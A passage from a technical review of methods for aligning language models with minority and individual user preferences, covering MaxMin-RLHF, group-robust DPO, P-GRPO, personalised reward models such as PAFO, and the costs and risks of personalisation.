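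They then tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. Judged by the preferences of the group that was the minority in the pooled runs, the MaxMin model beat the untuned model 56% to 60% of the time. Models from pooled training did so only 45% to 46% of the time when the majority was ten times as large, but the MaxMin runs drew 30 users from each group, so neither group was rare. The fairer comparison is with pooled training on equal groups. MaxMin's win rate was 2 to 8 points higher than that for one group and 1 to 2 points higher for the other. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

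### The lowest on what scale?

Choices don't reveal which group has the lowest utility, as Shirali and colleagues objected. In the worked case, the worst-group policy depends on where each group's utility scale starts, even if the developer knows both groups' utility gaps exactly (0.405 for the majority and 4.595 for the minority).

| Where each group's utility is zero | How often the policy gives A | Equivalent weight on the minority |
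|---|---|---|
| At its worst answer | 92% | 3% |
| At what the reference model gives it | 50% | 8% |
| At its best answer | 8% | 13% |

If the worst answer is scored as zero, the majority can never score above 0.405, so it looks badly off under almost any policy. The method is meant to protect the minority, but it then gives them a weight of only 3%, less than their 10% share of users. If the best answer is scored as zero, the objective minimises the largest group regret, and the minority nearly always gets B. If scores measure gains over the reference model, training leaves the model where it started, because anything one group gains the other loses.

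Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices leave each group's reward level undetermined. They respond that rewards which are linear in fixed features of the answer have definite levels. That makes the comparison between groups well defined, but the levels are still arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every answer's features could change which group comes lowest, even though it would change nobody's predicted choices, which depend on differences in reward between answers. A developer who uses this objective should choose the zero point deliberately. Measuring each group's gain over the reference model, or its regret, is easier to defend than using whatever levels the reward models happen to produce.

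### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, without separate reward models. They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is also the usual abbreviation for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a set of answers. The robust version minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

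minimise over π: the highest, over groups k, of L_DPO(π, D_k),

where D_k is group k's comparisons. Let N be the total number of comparisons and N_k the number from group k. At each step the algorithm draws one comparison at random and computes its loss ℓ. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · ℓ · N / N_k), where η is a step size, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the model in proportion to w_k · N / N_k. Groups with high accumulated losses gain weight.

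The factor N / N_k compensates for how rarely a small group appears. For a group with 1% of the data, the factor is 100, so each of its few comparisons can change the weights and the model substantially. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, under conditions that hold when only the model's last layer is trained. The guarantee covers only the loss on the collected comparisons, which a flexible model can lower by memorising a rare group's few examples.

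The method also puts the group's label in the prompt, so one model can answer different groups differently, whereas MaxMin-RLHF has to choose a single answer for groups that disagree. A flexible enough model with plenty of data could learn each group's ideal policy, and the weights would hardly matter. When flexibility or data is limited, the weights determine which group gets more of the training effort.

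In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the robust method gave a lower worst-group loss than either plain DPO or weighting by inverse group size. Its advantage over inverse-size weighting was small when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, inverse-size weighting had no effect because it gave both groups equal weight.

The test on survey data is more informative about the effect of group size. Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer as the preferred one. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and the robust version raised the worst country's accuracy and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst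 served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had supplied the most data, with 712 examples, and Egypt had supplied 570, compared with only 309 from China. Weighting by inverse size would have reduced Japan's influence. The model was already weakest on these two countries before preference tuning, so the problem came from what it had learned earlier, not from a shortage of comparisons.

None of the five countries was rare in this dataset, since even China supplied 12% of the examples.

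### When the worst-served group is also rare

Separate reward models help when groups disagree and each has enough data. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested separate reward models on their own, which they call Preference-Aware RLHF. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, clustered them by the answers they chose, and fitted a simple reward model to each cluster. Accuracy at predicting choices rose from 46.9% with a pooled reward model to 67.9% with separate ones, and the gap between the best and worst group narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

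Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the experiment tests conflicting tastes rather than rarity. The pooled baseline was also less accurate than a coin toss, which may account for part of the improvement. With a quarter of the raters held out, each group's accuracy is based on roughly 80 comparisons, giving a margin of error of about 11 points. The two largest gains, 28 and 33 points, are too big to be explained by sampling error, but it could explain the narrowing of the gap between groups. The researchers did not train a policy on these rewards, so the experiment does not show how to combine them.

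A rare group's reward model has little to learn from, and MaxMin-RLHF then optimises a bad estimate. The remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups weigh a common set of traits differently. In a separate model, group k's reward is the product of the answer's features and a parameter vector θ_k. SharedRep-RLHF writes that vector as

θ_k = B · w_k.

The matrix B has one column for each of K traits, such as brevity or correctness, and everyone's comparisons help to fit it. The vector w_k holds group k's non-negative weights on the traits, which add up to 1. These weights describe the group's tastes, unlike the training weights above. After fitting the rewards, the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and maximises the lowest group's reward as before.

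#### Does the error shrink with everybody's data?

Mukherjee and colleagues state that when groups share traits, the error bound for each group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons from all groups, not just from that group.

The bound can't be right as stated. If a group has supplied no comparisons, its weights w_k don't appear in the loss, so every choice of weights fits the data equally well. Yet the bound implies that the group's reward model will be accurate once other people have supplied enough data. The mistake is in the proof, which sums over all the groups' comparisons, each group with its own error, and then treats every term as if it contained the same group's error.

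Sharing can still save a lot of data. If answers have 768 features and there are 16 traits, a separate model must learn 768 numbers from the group's own comparisons, while a shared one must learn only 15, because the sixteenth weight follows from the rest. If error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of numbers to learn to comparisons available, sharing cuts the part of the error that depends on the group's own data to about a seventh. That part still shrinks further only if the group supplies more comparisons. The saving also depends on learning the relevant traits from other people's choices. If nobody outside a rare group cares about, say, religious dietary rules, the model can't learn from the majority's comparisons to recognise answers that respect them.

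The experiments used two groups and either 2 or 16 traits. With at least as many traits as groups, each group can have its own trait, so sharing traits doesn't restrict the reward models, and the best fit is the same as if they were fitted separately. Any advantage from sharing in these experiments must come from something else, perhaps the majority's data shaping the shared layer early in a short training run.

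#### The results

In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the school mathematics test, a correct answer counted for 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step Socratic explanation for the minority. Automatic scorers supplied all the preferences. The table gives the minority's average score under each method.

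| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true scores of both the minority and the majority achieved minority scores of 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. When the minority's share was 1%, SharedRep-RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap to that policy on film reviews.

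The majority gained even more than the minority at the same share, with an average score of 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.693 under SharedRep-RLHF. The majority supplied 99% of the data, so a shortage of its own data can't explain its lower score under MaxMin-RLHF. More likely, training on the minority's badly estimated reward pushed the policy toward responses that suited neither group, which would mean that a poor reward estimate for a rare group harms the majority too.

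On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority better than SharedRep-RLHF did when the minority made up 15% or 20% of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues say this came at the majority's expense, which fits the 20% result but not the 15% one, where the majority also scored slightly higher under MaxMin-RLHF (0.538 against 0.530). The minority's score under SharedRep-RLHF fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as its share of the data grew, whereas better estimation would have raised it. MaxMin-RLHF's scores fluctuate so much that results may differ between training runs by far more than the reported margins of a few thousandths.

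A further test used conversations from HH-RLHF, with a minority that cared only about helpfulness and a majority that cared mostly about harmlessness. When the minority's share was 1%, its score rose from −0.038 to 0.017 under SharedRep-RLHF. But the majority was the worse-off group, and its score fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Both methods are meant to raise the lowest group's score, so SharedRep-RLHF did worse by that measure.

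Sharing traits looks worth trying when a group has less than about a tenth of the data. But the evidence comes from small models and from artificial minorities, which researchers built by formula to have preferences that overlap with the majority's.

### How normalising rewards can hold a group back

Even with a good reward for each group, the reinforcement learning step can favour some groups over others. Training algorithms usually subtract a typical reward from each answer's reward and divide by a typical spread. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers worth encouraging and negative for the rest.

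Problems can arise if each answer's reward is compared with an average over all users. Suppose answers for the majority average 0.8 and answers for a rare group, whose wishes are harder to meet, average 0.3. If the rare group makes up a tenth of the batch, the overall average is 0.75. Two answers for one of its members score 0.2 and 0.4. Both are well below 0.75, so training discourages both, including the one the user would prefer. Over many samples, this shared penalty cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two answers, but it adds noise, and a rare group has the fewest samples to average that noise out.

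Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose normalising each reward by the history of the user's own preference group. The team, from Apple, calls the method P-GRPO. For a user in group k the advantage becomes

(R − μ_k) / σ_k,

where R is the answer's reward, and μ_k and σ_k are the running mean and standard deviation of all rewards seen so far for that group. Storing three numbers per group is enough to keep these up to date.

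The paper presents this as a cure for a bias in group relative policy optimisation, but that algorithm compares several answers to the same user's prompt, so it doesn't mix users in the way just described. In the paper's numerical example of the bias, three groups' answers succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, and their average absolute advantages are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. P-GRPO's formula gives the same three values.

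P-GRPO and the standard algorithm do differ when answers' scores vary more on some prompts than on others. If two answers score 0.30 and 0.32, the standard algorithm assigns them advantages of −1 and +1. It would assign the same advantages to scores of 0.1 and 0.6. If the group's scores usually have a spread of 0.2, P-GRPO's advantages differ by 0.1 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. Giving larger differences more weight could help any group, not only rare ones.

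In the main test, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had to pick the film that a real user watched next. With users grouped into ten demographic clusters, P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%, a statistically significant gain. A separate comparison in the paper shows a smaller gain, from 63.8% to 65.8%. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 points.

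That narrowing is weak evidence, because the gap is an unstable measure. Wang and colleagues also ran P-GRPO with a single cluster and with random cluster labels. They describe both as equivalent to using one average for everybody, yet the gap was 10.1 points in one run and 18.4 in the other. They didn't vary how common each group was, so the claim that P-GRPO protects rare preferences remains untested.

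### Objections and replies

Most of these methods require group labels, but at different stages. MaxMin-RLHF uses them only to fit the reward models, then gives everyone the same policy. Ramesh and colleagues' method needs a label in every prompt, including prompts from users of the finished product. Clustering can supply missing labels, but it may miss a group that makes up 1% of the population. That group would then have no reward model of its own, so the objective couldn't target its reward.

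Wrong cluster labels may widen the accuracy gap between clusters more than having no labels at all. When Wang and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the labels with random ones, accuracy was 73.9%, still above the standard algorithm's, but the gap was 18.7 points, compared with 12.5 without any labels. Because the gap is so unstable, this result suggests a risk but doesn't establish it. Using 25% random labels did little damage to either measure, which is somewhat reassuring for developers whose labels are mostly right.

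Another objection is that worst-group training optimizes for whichever group is hardest to please, whatever the reason. For example, if one group of users clicks at random, their reward model will be nearly flat, so no policy can raise their score much. If that score is the lowest, training continues to optimize for it while the KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and everyone else loses the benefit of tuning.

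The DPO version avoids arbitrary utility levels, because its loss uses only differences in utility, but it is vulnerable to noise in another way. In the worked case, the majority's choices are so close to even that no model can get the majority's loss below 0.673, while the minority's could fall to 0.056. The objective counts only the highest loss, so it reaches its minimum once the majority's loss is 0.673 and the minority's is no higher. With λ at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the minority's loss falls to that level when its members get B 60% of the time, although they choose B 99% of the time. In practice training would probably continue past this point, since the minority keeps some weight, but this would not improve the objective.

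Mukherjee and colleagues go too far in stating that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy is most spread out, which usually means the one with the mildest or noisiest preferences. A group that values two answers at 0 and 1 is worse off under every policy than one that values them at 10 and 10.5, even though the second has the milder preference. The paper's estimate of how much data it takes to identify the worst-off group relies on this claim, so the estimate is also doubtful.

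A developer can reduce the influence of noise by subtracting the lowest loss achievable for each group, so that the objective measures only avoidable loss. Estimating that minimum takes repeated judgements from the group, which a rare group may not be able to supply. A cruder safeguard is to cap each group's weight at, say, five times its share of users. A cap also limits how much an extreme group, or an organised one that deliberately rates everything badly, can affect other users. No weighting helps if a group's ratings reward harm, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, because giving those ratings more weight would reinforce the harmful behaviour.

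Developers are most likely to object that training for the worst-served group makes the assistant worse for everyone else. Suppose one policy scores 0.90 for the majority and 0.50 for a rare group, while another scores 0.56 and 0.55. A worst-group objective ranks the second higher, even if the rare group is one user in 10,000. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and can lower average performance. They offer a version with a parameter that balances the worst group's result against the average, but leave open how to set it.

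The usual way of reporting results can hide losses for the majority. *APPA* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting group weights when training data stay spread across separate holders, reports the average of the groups' scores alongside the lowest. That average counts every group equally, regardless of size. If a group making up 1% of users goes from 0.50 to 0.70 while the majority drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the average across groups rises from 0.70 to 0.75, but the average across users falls from 0.896 to 0.799. Developers should report the user average too.

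Defenders can reply that the majority loses much only when groups want incompatible things. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the larger groups did not lose when training also served the smaller one, and a film review that is both short and positive pleases people who want either quality. Instead of maximising the utility of the worst-served group, a developer can also maximise average utility on condition that no group gets less than it did from the reference model. This prevents tuning from leaving a rare group worse off than before, which is the harm hardest to excuse, and it doesn't require the majority to give up a lot so that a few people can gain a little.

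A floor helps little when groups want opposite answers to the same question. In the worked case it forbids every change, because each step towards A hurts the minority and each step towards B hurts the majority. A model can improve on the reference model for both groups only by giving them different answers, which requires some information about the person asking.

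## Learning individual preferences from few comparisons

An assistant can tailor its answers to each user only if it has evidence of what that user wants. A personalised reward model uses this evidence to give answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y, u) that is specific to user u, instead of one score for everybody. Few people will supply the thousands of comparisons needed to train such a model for them alone, so practical methods also rely on what was learned from other users. Those users' preferences may be a poor guide to what someone with rare preferences wants.

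### Shared features and personal weights

The simplest design applies the idea behind SharedRep-RLHF to individuals. Everyone's comparisons help to fit a few features, φ₁ to φ_K, and each user adds only a short vector of weights:

r(x, y, u) = w_{u,1} · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_{u,K} · φ_K(x, y).

Take two features, brevity and caution, each running from 0 to 1. The average user has a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on caution (with β absorbed into the weights). The Bradley–Terry model then gives a new user a 73% chance of preferring a brief answer without caveats to a long one with them. The new user makes four choices:

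| Choice | Lead in brevity | Lead in caution |
|---|---|---|
| Brief over long, equally cautious | +1 | 0 |
| Cautious over plain, equally long | 0 | +1 |
| Long and cautious over brief and plain | −1 | +1 |
| Long and cautious over brief and plain | −1 | +1 |

Write d for the pair of leads in each row. The fitted weights are those that maximise

Σ log σ(w · d) − ½ ‖w − w̄‖²,

where w̄ holds the average user's weights. The second term penalises straying from the average. Without it, the four choices have no best fit, because weights of 1 and 2 already predict all of them and doubling the weights always improves the score. With the penalty, the best weights are about 0.58 for brevity and 1.04 for caution. The predicted chance that this user prefers the long, cautious answer has gone from 27% to 61%.

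The fitted weights also depend on which answers the user compares. If the user had made the last choice in the table four times, the weights would have been −0.03 and 1.03. Repeating that choice shows only that the user cares more about caution than brevity, so the fit moves both weights by the same amount and misses the user's preference for short answers.

The penalty does almost no harm to typical users but slows learning about unusual ones. If the average weights put the brief answer ahead by 3 instead of 1, a user who chose the long, cautious answer three times would still have only a 50% predicted chance of preferring it. Someone with rare preferences therefore needs more comparisons than a typical user to get equally good predictions.

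### What each method needs from a new user

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the weights with a short learned summary of a user's past comparisons. One network, the encoder, produces the summary, and a second network uses it to score answers (Dong, Hu and colleagues, *When Personalization Meets Reality*, 2025). A new user has to supply some comparisons, but the developer doesn't have to retrain anything.

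P-RLHF, from Li and colleagues (2024), learns a separate vector for every user and puts it in front of the prompt. Training minimises the average of

−α · log P(choice | user) − (1 − α) · log P(choice | generic user),

so the same model also learns to score answers for a generic user. Newcomers can get the generic scores straight away, but they have no vector of their own until the developer trains one.

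LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025) and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) work much like the two-feature example. They are called low-rank methods because they describe a table of every user's score for every answer using a few features per answer and a few weights per user. With 1,000 users and 10,000 answers, the table has 10 million entries, but five features per answer and five weights per user describe it with 55,000 numbers. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting.

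Meta reward modelling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *One Adapts to Any*, keeps this structure but also learns where the fitting should start. During training, it splits each user's comparisons in two. It uses one part to take a single step from common starting weights w₀:

w_u = w₀ + η · Σ [1 − σ(w₀ · d)] · d,

where η is the step size. It then checks the new weights on the other part, and adjusts w₀ and the features so that the step works better next time. In the two-feature example, one step with η at 0.5 gives weights of 0.40 and 0.98, close to the full fit. The training objective also gives more weight to users whose choices remain hard to predict after the step.

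| Method | What it learns from existing users | What it needs from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | How to summarise comparisons, and how to score answers from the summary | Some comparisons |
| P-RLHF | A vector for each user and one for a generic user | Nothing for generic scores; comparisons and more training for personal ones |
| LoRe, PReF | Shared features | Enough comparisons to fit a few weights |
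| Meta reward modelling | Shared features and starting weights | A few comparisons and a training step or two |

Dong and colleagues tested how well methods adapt to simulated newcomers who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Group preference optimisation (GPO), which, like VPL, takes a user's comparisons as input without retraining, performed best. It came close to the accuracy of individual reward models trained on about 100,000 comparisons each. Giving newcomers the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using a non-personalised one. However, unlike real people, the simulated users never contradicted themselves.

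### Whether other people's choices reveal the right features

As with SharedRep-RLHF, a model can learn a feature only from people who care about it. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) makes this precise. If the model's features are wrong by an amount g, user u's score is wrong by w_u · g. The average squared error over users is

gᵀ G g, where G is the average of w_u w_uᵀ.

If the users' weights span every direction, G has full rank and this quantity is positive for any error, so at least one user's choices will reveal the mistake. Kang's user-diversity condition is weaker and covers only errors large enough to change which answer is best.

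Kang proves that when the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favours whichever answer looks best stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Both results assume a fixed, finite set of users, each with one best answer that leads the others by some minimum margin.

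The second result is empty because, under the paper's assumptions, the condition always holds. It could fail only if two models had almost the same user weights, differed in their features in ways that hardly affected any user's scores, and still recommended answers of noticeably different quality. But if the scores are almost the same, neither model can recommend an answer much worse than the other's. Diversity also doesn't appear in the paper's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset.

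Diversity among existing users matters for people who are not yet in the data, whom the theorems don't cover. Suppose every existing user cares equally about brevity and caution. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two features, so a model could confuse one with the other and still predict every choice. A newcomer who likes brevity and dislikes caution would then get poor answers, and more comparisons from that person would not help if only that person's feature weights can change.

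Meeting the condition may not be enough in practice for a rare group. If only 1% of users care about a feature, errors in it add a hundredth as much to the average squared error as they would if everyone cared equally. In Kang's bound, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the group's share. This is probably pessimistic, but it shows how slowly a model may learn a feature that matters to few people.

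Kang's simulation had ten users with diverse preferences and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Regret levelled off as predicted, but the simulation doesn't test whether a user's preferences can be learned from a handful of comparisons.

### Hidden types in anonymous data

Developers may know only that their users fall into several types, without knowing who belongs to which. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that a choice between two answers can reveal nothing about these types. Suppose half of users have a weight of +3 on caution and the other half have −3. For any two answers, one half prefers the first as strongly as the other half prefers the second, so each answer wins 50% of the time. The data would look the same if nobody cared about caution, however many people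 the developer asked.

Asking people to choose among three answers distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. If the answers have caution scores of 1, 0 and −1, about 48% of the divided population choose each extreme and only 5% choose the middle. In the indifferent population, a third choose each answer. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice from three per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited users, linear rewards and enough variety among the answers.

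According to the paper's abstract, two-way comparisons fail for any finite amount of data per user, but the counterexample works only if each person supplies one comparison. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations, as in the worked case. Personalised reward models always record who made each comparison, so the result matters less for them than for pooled, anonymous datasets. Even after the distribution is recovered, identifying a particular person's type still requires choices from that person.

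*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) finds that when people with no preference have to pick an answer anyway, anonymous two-way data can't separate indifference from real disagreement. A better estimation method doesn't help, so developers have to collect richer answers, for example by letting people say they have no preference.

Chidambaram and colleagues find types in data with annotator IDs by using a softer form of the clustering in MaxMin-RLHF. They estimate the probability that an annotator belongs to each type, rather than assigning the annotator to a single type. This probability is proportional to the type's share of the population multiplied by the chance that someone of that type would make all of the annotator's choices. They then tune one policy per type with DPO, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. A final stage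 can combine the policies into one that minimises the largest group regret.

This makes rare types harder to recognise. Suppose each choice an annotator makes is four times as likely if they belong to a certain type as if they don't. After three choices, the probability that they belong to it is 57% if the type makes up 2% of people, but only 6% if it makes up 0.1%. For the rarer type, it takes five choices to pass 50%. Two more comparisons take little effort, but they help only if the method has already discovered the type, which requires enough other people of the same type.

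### How personalised models treat rare users

Giving a reward model information about the user doesn't by itself stop common preferences from dominating. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two sets of simulated users in which some preferences were much rarer than others. The first set, Personal-LLM, had 100 users, each with preferences defined by a mixture of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15 users whose choices the others shared least. The second set, DSP, had 500 users who each preferred one of five writing styles. One style had 60% of the users, another had 25%, and the three minority styles had 5% each.

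The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF, minority reweighted | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
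| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

VPL was less accurate for the minority than the plain model on both datasets. Its accuracy on DSP was 31%, far below chance, which suggests that it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to everyone. P-RLHF did much better but left a gap of 19 points on Personal-LLM. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training loss, which adds up everyone's comparisons, so common preferences have more influence even when the model could represent rare ones.

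Accuracy may not always be lower for small user groups. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.32% accuracy averaged over comparisons and 65.21% averaged over user groups, which gives small groups the same weight as large ones. If accuracy had been much worse for small groups, the second figure would have been clearly lower.

PAFO, short for Pareto fairness optimisation, tries to improve minority accuracy without making the majority pay for it. It trains in three stages:

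1. Train a P-RLHF-style model on everyone's comparisons. The majority dominates these data, so this model becomes the majority's teacher.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's comparisons alone. These are the minority teachers.
3. Train one student model, starting from a minority teacher, on everyone's comparisons. For each comparison, the student learns to match the preference probability given by the teacher for that user's group.

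The last stage is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. If a teacher scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the probability that the chosen answer is preferred is σ(2), or 88%, and the student is trained to predict that probability rather than just pick the winner. The training loss combines a term for matching the teacher's probability with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Developers need group labels during training, but the finished student uses only the user's learned vector and some past choices.

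Separate teachers alone would not have been a good solution, because a user assigned to the wrong group would get poor predictions. On DSP, the minority teachers reached 82.73% accuracy on minority comparisons but only 49.41% on the majority's. The student is less accurate than the minority teachers on minority comparisons, but it serves both groups. In one test, a simulated user with literary tastes preferred job-hunting advice written in verse. P-RLHF scored a plain answer 3.8 points above the poem, while PAFO scored the poem 0.7 points above the plain answer.

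PAFO was more accurate than P-RLHF for both the minority and the majority on both datasets. It was not strictly a Pareto improvement over the plain model, because its majority accuracy on DSP was slightly lower, at 78.72% against 78.76%. That difference, about four comparisons in 8,500, is too small to count as harm.

Some of the gains are also small. The minority in Personal-LLM has only 300 test comparisons, and PAFO's lead over reweighting there is five comparisons. The researchers tried multiplying the minority's weight only by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whereas equalising the groups' influence on DSP would have taken a factor of almost six. Better-tuned reweighting might therefore have done more for the minority, though it might also have served the majority less well.

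PAFO's theory doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement either. The proof assumes that on every comparison, the teacher gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the student does, but real teachers sometimes get comparisons wrong. The same simulated people were also used for training and testing, with 20 comparisons per person in each, so the tests don't show how well PAFO would work for someone new.

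Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A plain reward model did not capture this user's unusual preferences and P-RLHF helped only partly, but a separate reward model trained on the user's own comparisons preserved them. However, that user had supplied tens of thousands of comparisons. A rare user with few comparisons has to rely on what the model learns from all users, which the majority influences.

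### Real people and plain baselines

Personalised reward models have often done no better than plain ones on real people's feedback. Cai and colleagues tested several methods on PRISM, using data from 1,287 participants with an average of six conversations each. For participants left out of the main training, the plain Bradley–Terry model predicted 64.2% of choices, VPL 64.0% and LoRe 63.1%. Meta reward modelling predicted 64.9% with the same underlying features as the others, and 65.2% with a newer set. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new annotator, LoRe beat the plain model by 0.8 points and meta reward modelling beat it by 1.2.

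Kang cites conflicting results in the wider literature. The papers that introduced LoRe and PReF reported gains over plain baselines, but Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that plain baselines often matched or beat personalised methods at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

People in some datasets may agree too much for personalisation to help. Dong and colleagues calculated that each of five annotators of Reddit summaries agreed with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time. On this data, the methods they tested performed about equally well, except for one that only showed the model past examples. On synthetic data built around opposite preferences, accuracy differed by as much as 36% between methods.

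Average accuracy can also hide gains for rare users. Raising accuracy from 40% to 70% for 1% of users would add only 0.3 percentage points to the average, less than the variation between repeated runs on PRISM.

Accuracy figures for the worst-served users can mislead when each user has little test data, because a low figure for people selected for their low scores may be mostly chance. With meta reward modelling, the worst tenth of PRISM participants had an average accuracy of 37.9%. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. The developer should therefore identify the group first and then measure its accuracy on separate data.

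*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate personal preference from general quality. It contains pairs of answers to 2,830 questions. One answer in each pair was written to meet the asker's own criteria, and the other to ignore them. Human annotators scored the first kind above 4.8 out of 5 on those criteria and the second kind below 1.5. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the answer that met the asker's criteria at most 75.94% of the time across three subject areas.

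That score is hard to interpret because Gemini did not see the user's profile in the main test. It could still do better than chance because the rejected answers were somewhat worse in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness against about 4.9 for the chosen ones. VPL and GPO, which were tuned for the task, reached only 58% to 68%, though both clearly beat a plain model tuned from the same base in two of the three areas. The dataset has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt these methods, and the results don't show how well VPL and GPO learn from several comparisons.

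After predicting a preference, an assistant still has to use it well. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) started from 550 real conversations and, like many memory features, had a language model extract facts about the user and add the relevant ones to later prompts. The models often generalised too far, for example by inferring from a single translation request that someone was learning French. They also marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant to a new prompt, while human annotators marked only about 20%.

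Even when the models received only facts that annotators had marked as relevant, annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones. Personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only slightly above neutral on average, and personalisation made answers from two open models worse. Language model judges gave higher scores than people did, and several gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's traits, which made no difference to the human raters. An evaluation that relies on such judges may therefore reward an assistant for mentioning what it remembers about a user.

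The three annotators who did the rating had not written the conversations themselves, and they agreed only modestly with one another. They could have missed benefits that the users would have noticed, so the result is a reason for concern about how current assistants use personal facts, but it doesn't prove that users gain nothing. It is less relevant to methods that learn weights from choices, because those methods don't need to describe a person's traits in words.

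### What personalisation can cost

Tuning a reward model to one person's preferences can damage abilities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and tuned it to individual users. Its accuracy on standard tests of those two abilities fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalisation tax. The loss was large on the two synthetic datasets and almost absent on the Reddit summaries. The researchers did not check how much of it would carry over to an assistant trained on these reward models.

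This tax could be larger for a rare group. Its members' preferences differ most from what the model has already learned, so fitting them may require larger changes, and a developer who tracks average safety would hardly notice. Personalisation also fits harmful preferences as readily as harmless ones. If a gambler rewards encouragement to gamble, a personalised reward model will learn to score it highly for that gambler. It will not have to infer which users respond this way, as the models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues did.

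Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their existing values or make manipulation easier, and proposes personalising only within safety limits that apply to everyone. With shared features, one way to do this is to add a common safety score s that no user can alter:

r(x, y, u) = s(x, y) + w_u · φ(x, y).

Under this formula, a harmful answer can still outscore a safe one if it loses 2 points on s but gains 3 from the user's weights. To prevent this, the developer has to cap the personal part of the score below the safety penalty, or remove unsafe answers before scoring the rest. Either safeguard works only if s detects the harm, which may require knowing that the user is vulnerable.

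## Choosing cautiously when data on a user are scarce

A personalised reward model scores every answer for every user, even one who has made only four choices, but the score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If the assistant always gives the highest-scoring answer, it will rely on a guess about a rare user as much as on a well-tested estimate for a typical one. Developers can correct for this by lowering scores more when they are more uncertain.

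### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a group likes ten new answers as much as the current one, so its members would choose each new answer half the time. A developer collects 20 comparisons for each new answer. The observed rates will scatter around 50%, and the highest of the ten will average about 67%. A developer who adopts that answer will expect an improvement that doesn't exist. Each estimate is right on average, but picking the highest favours answers whose rates were raised by chance. With 200 comparisons per answer, the highest rate would average only about 55%.

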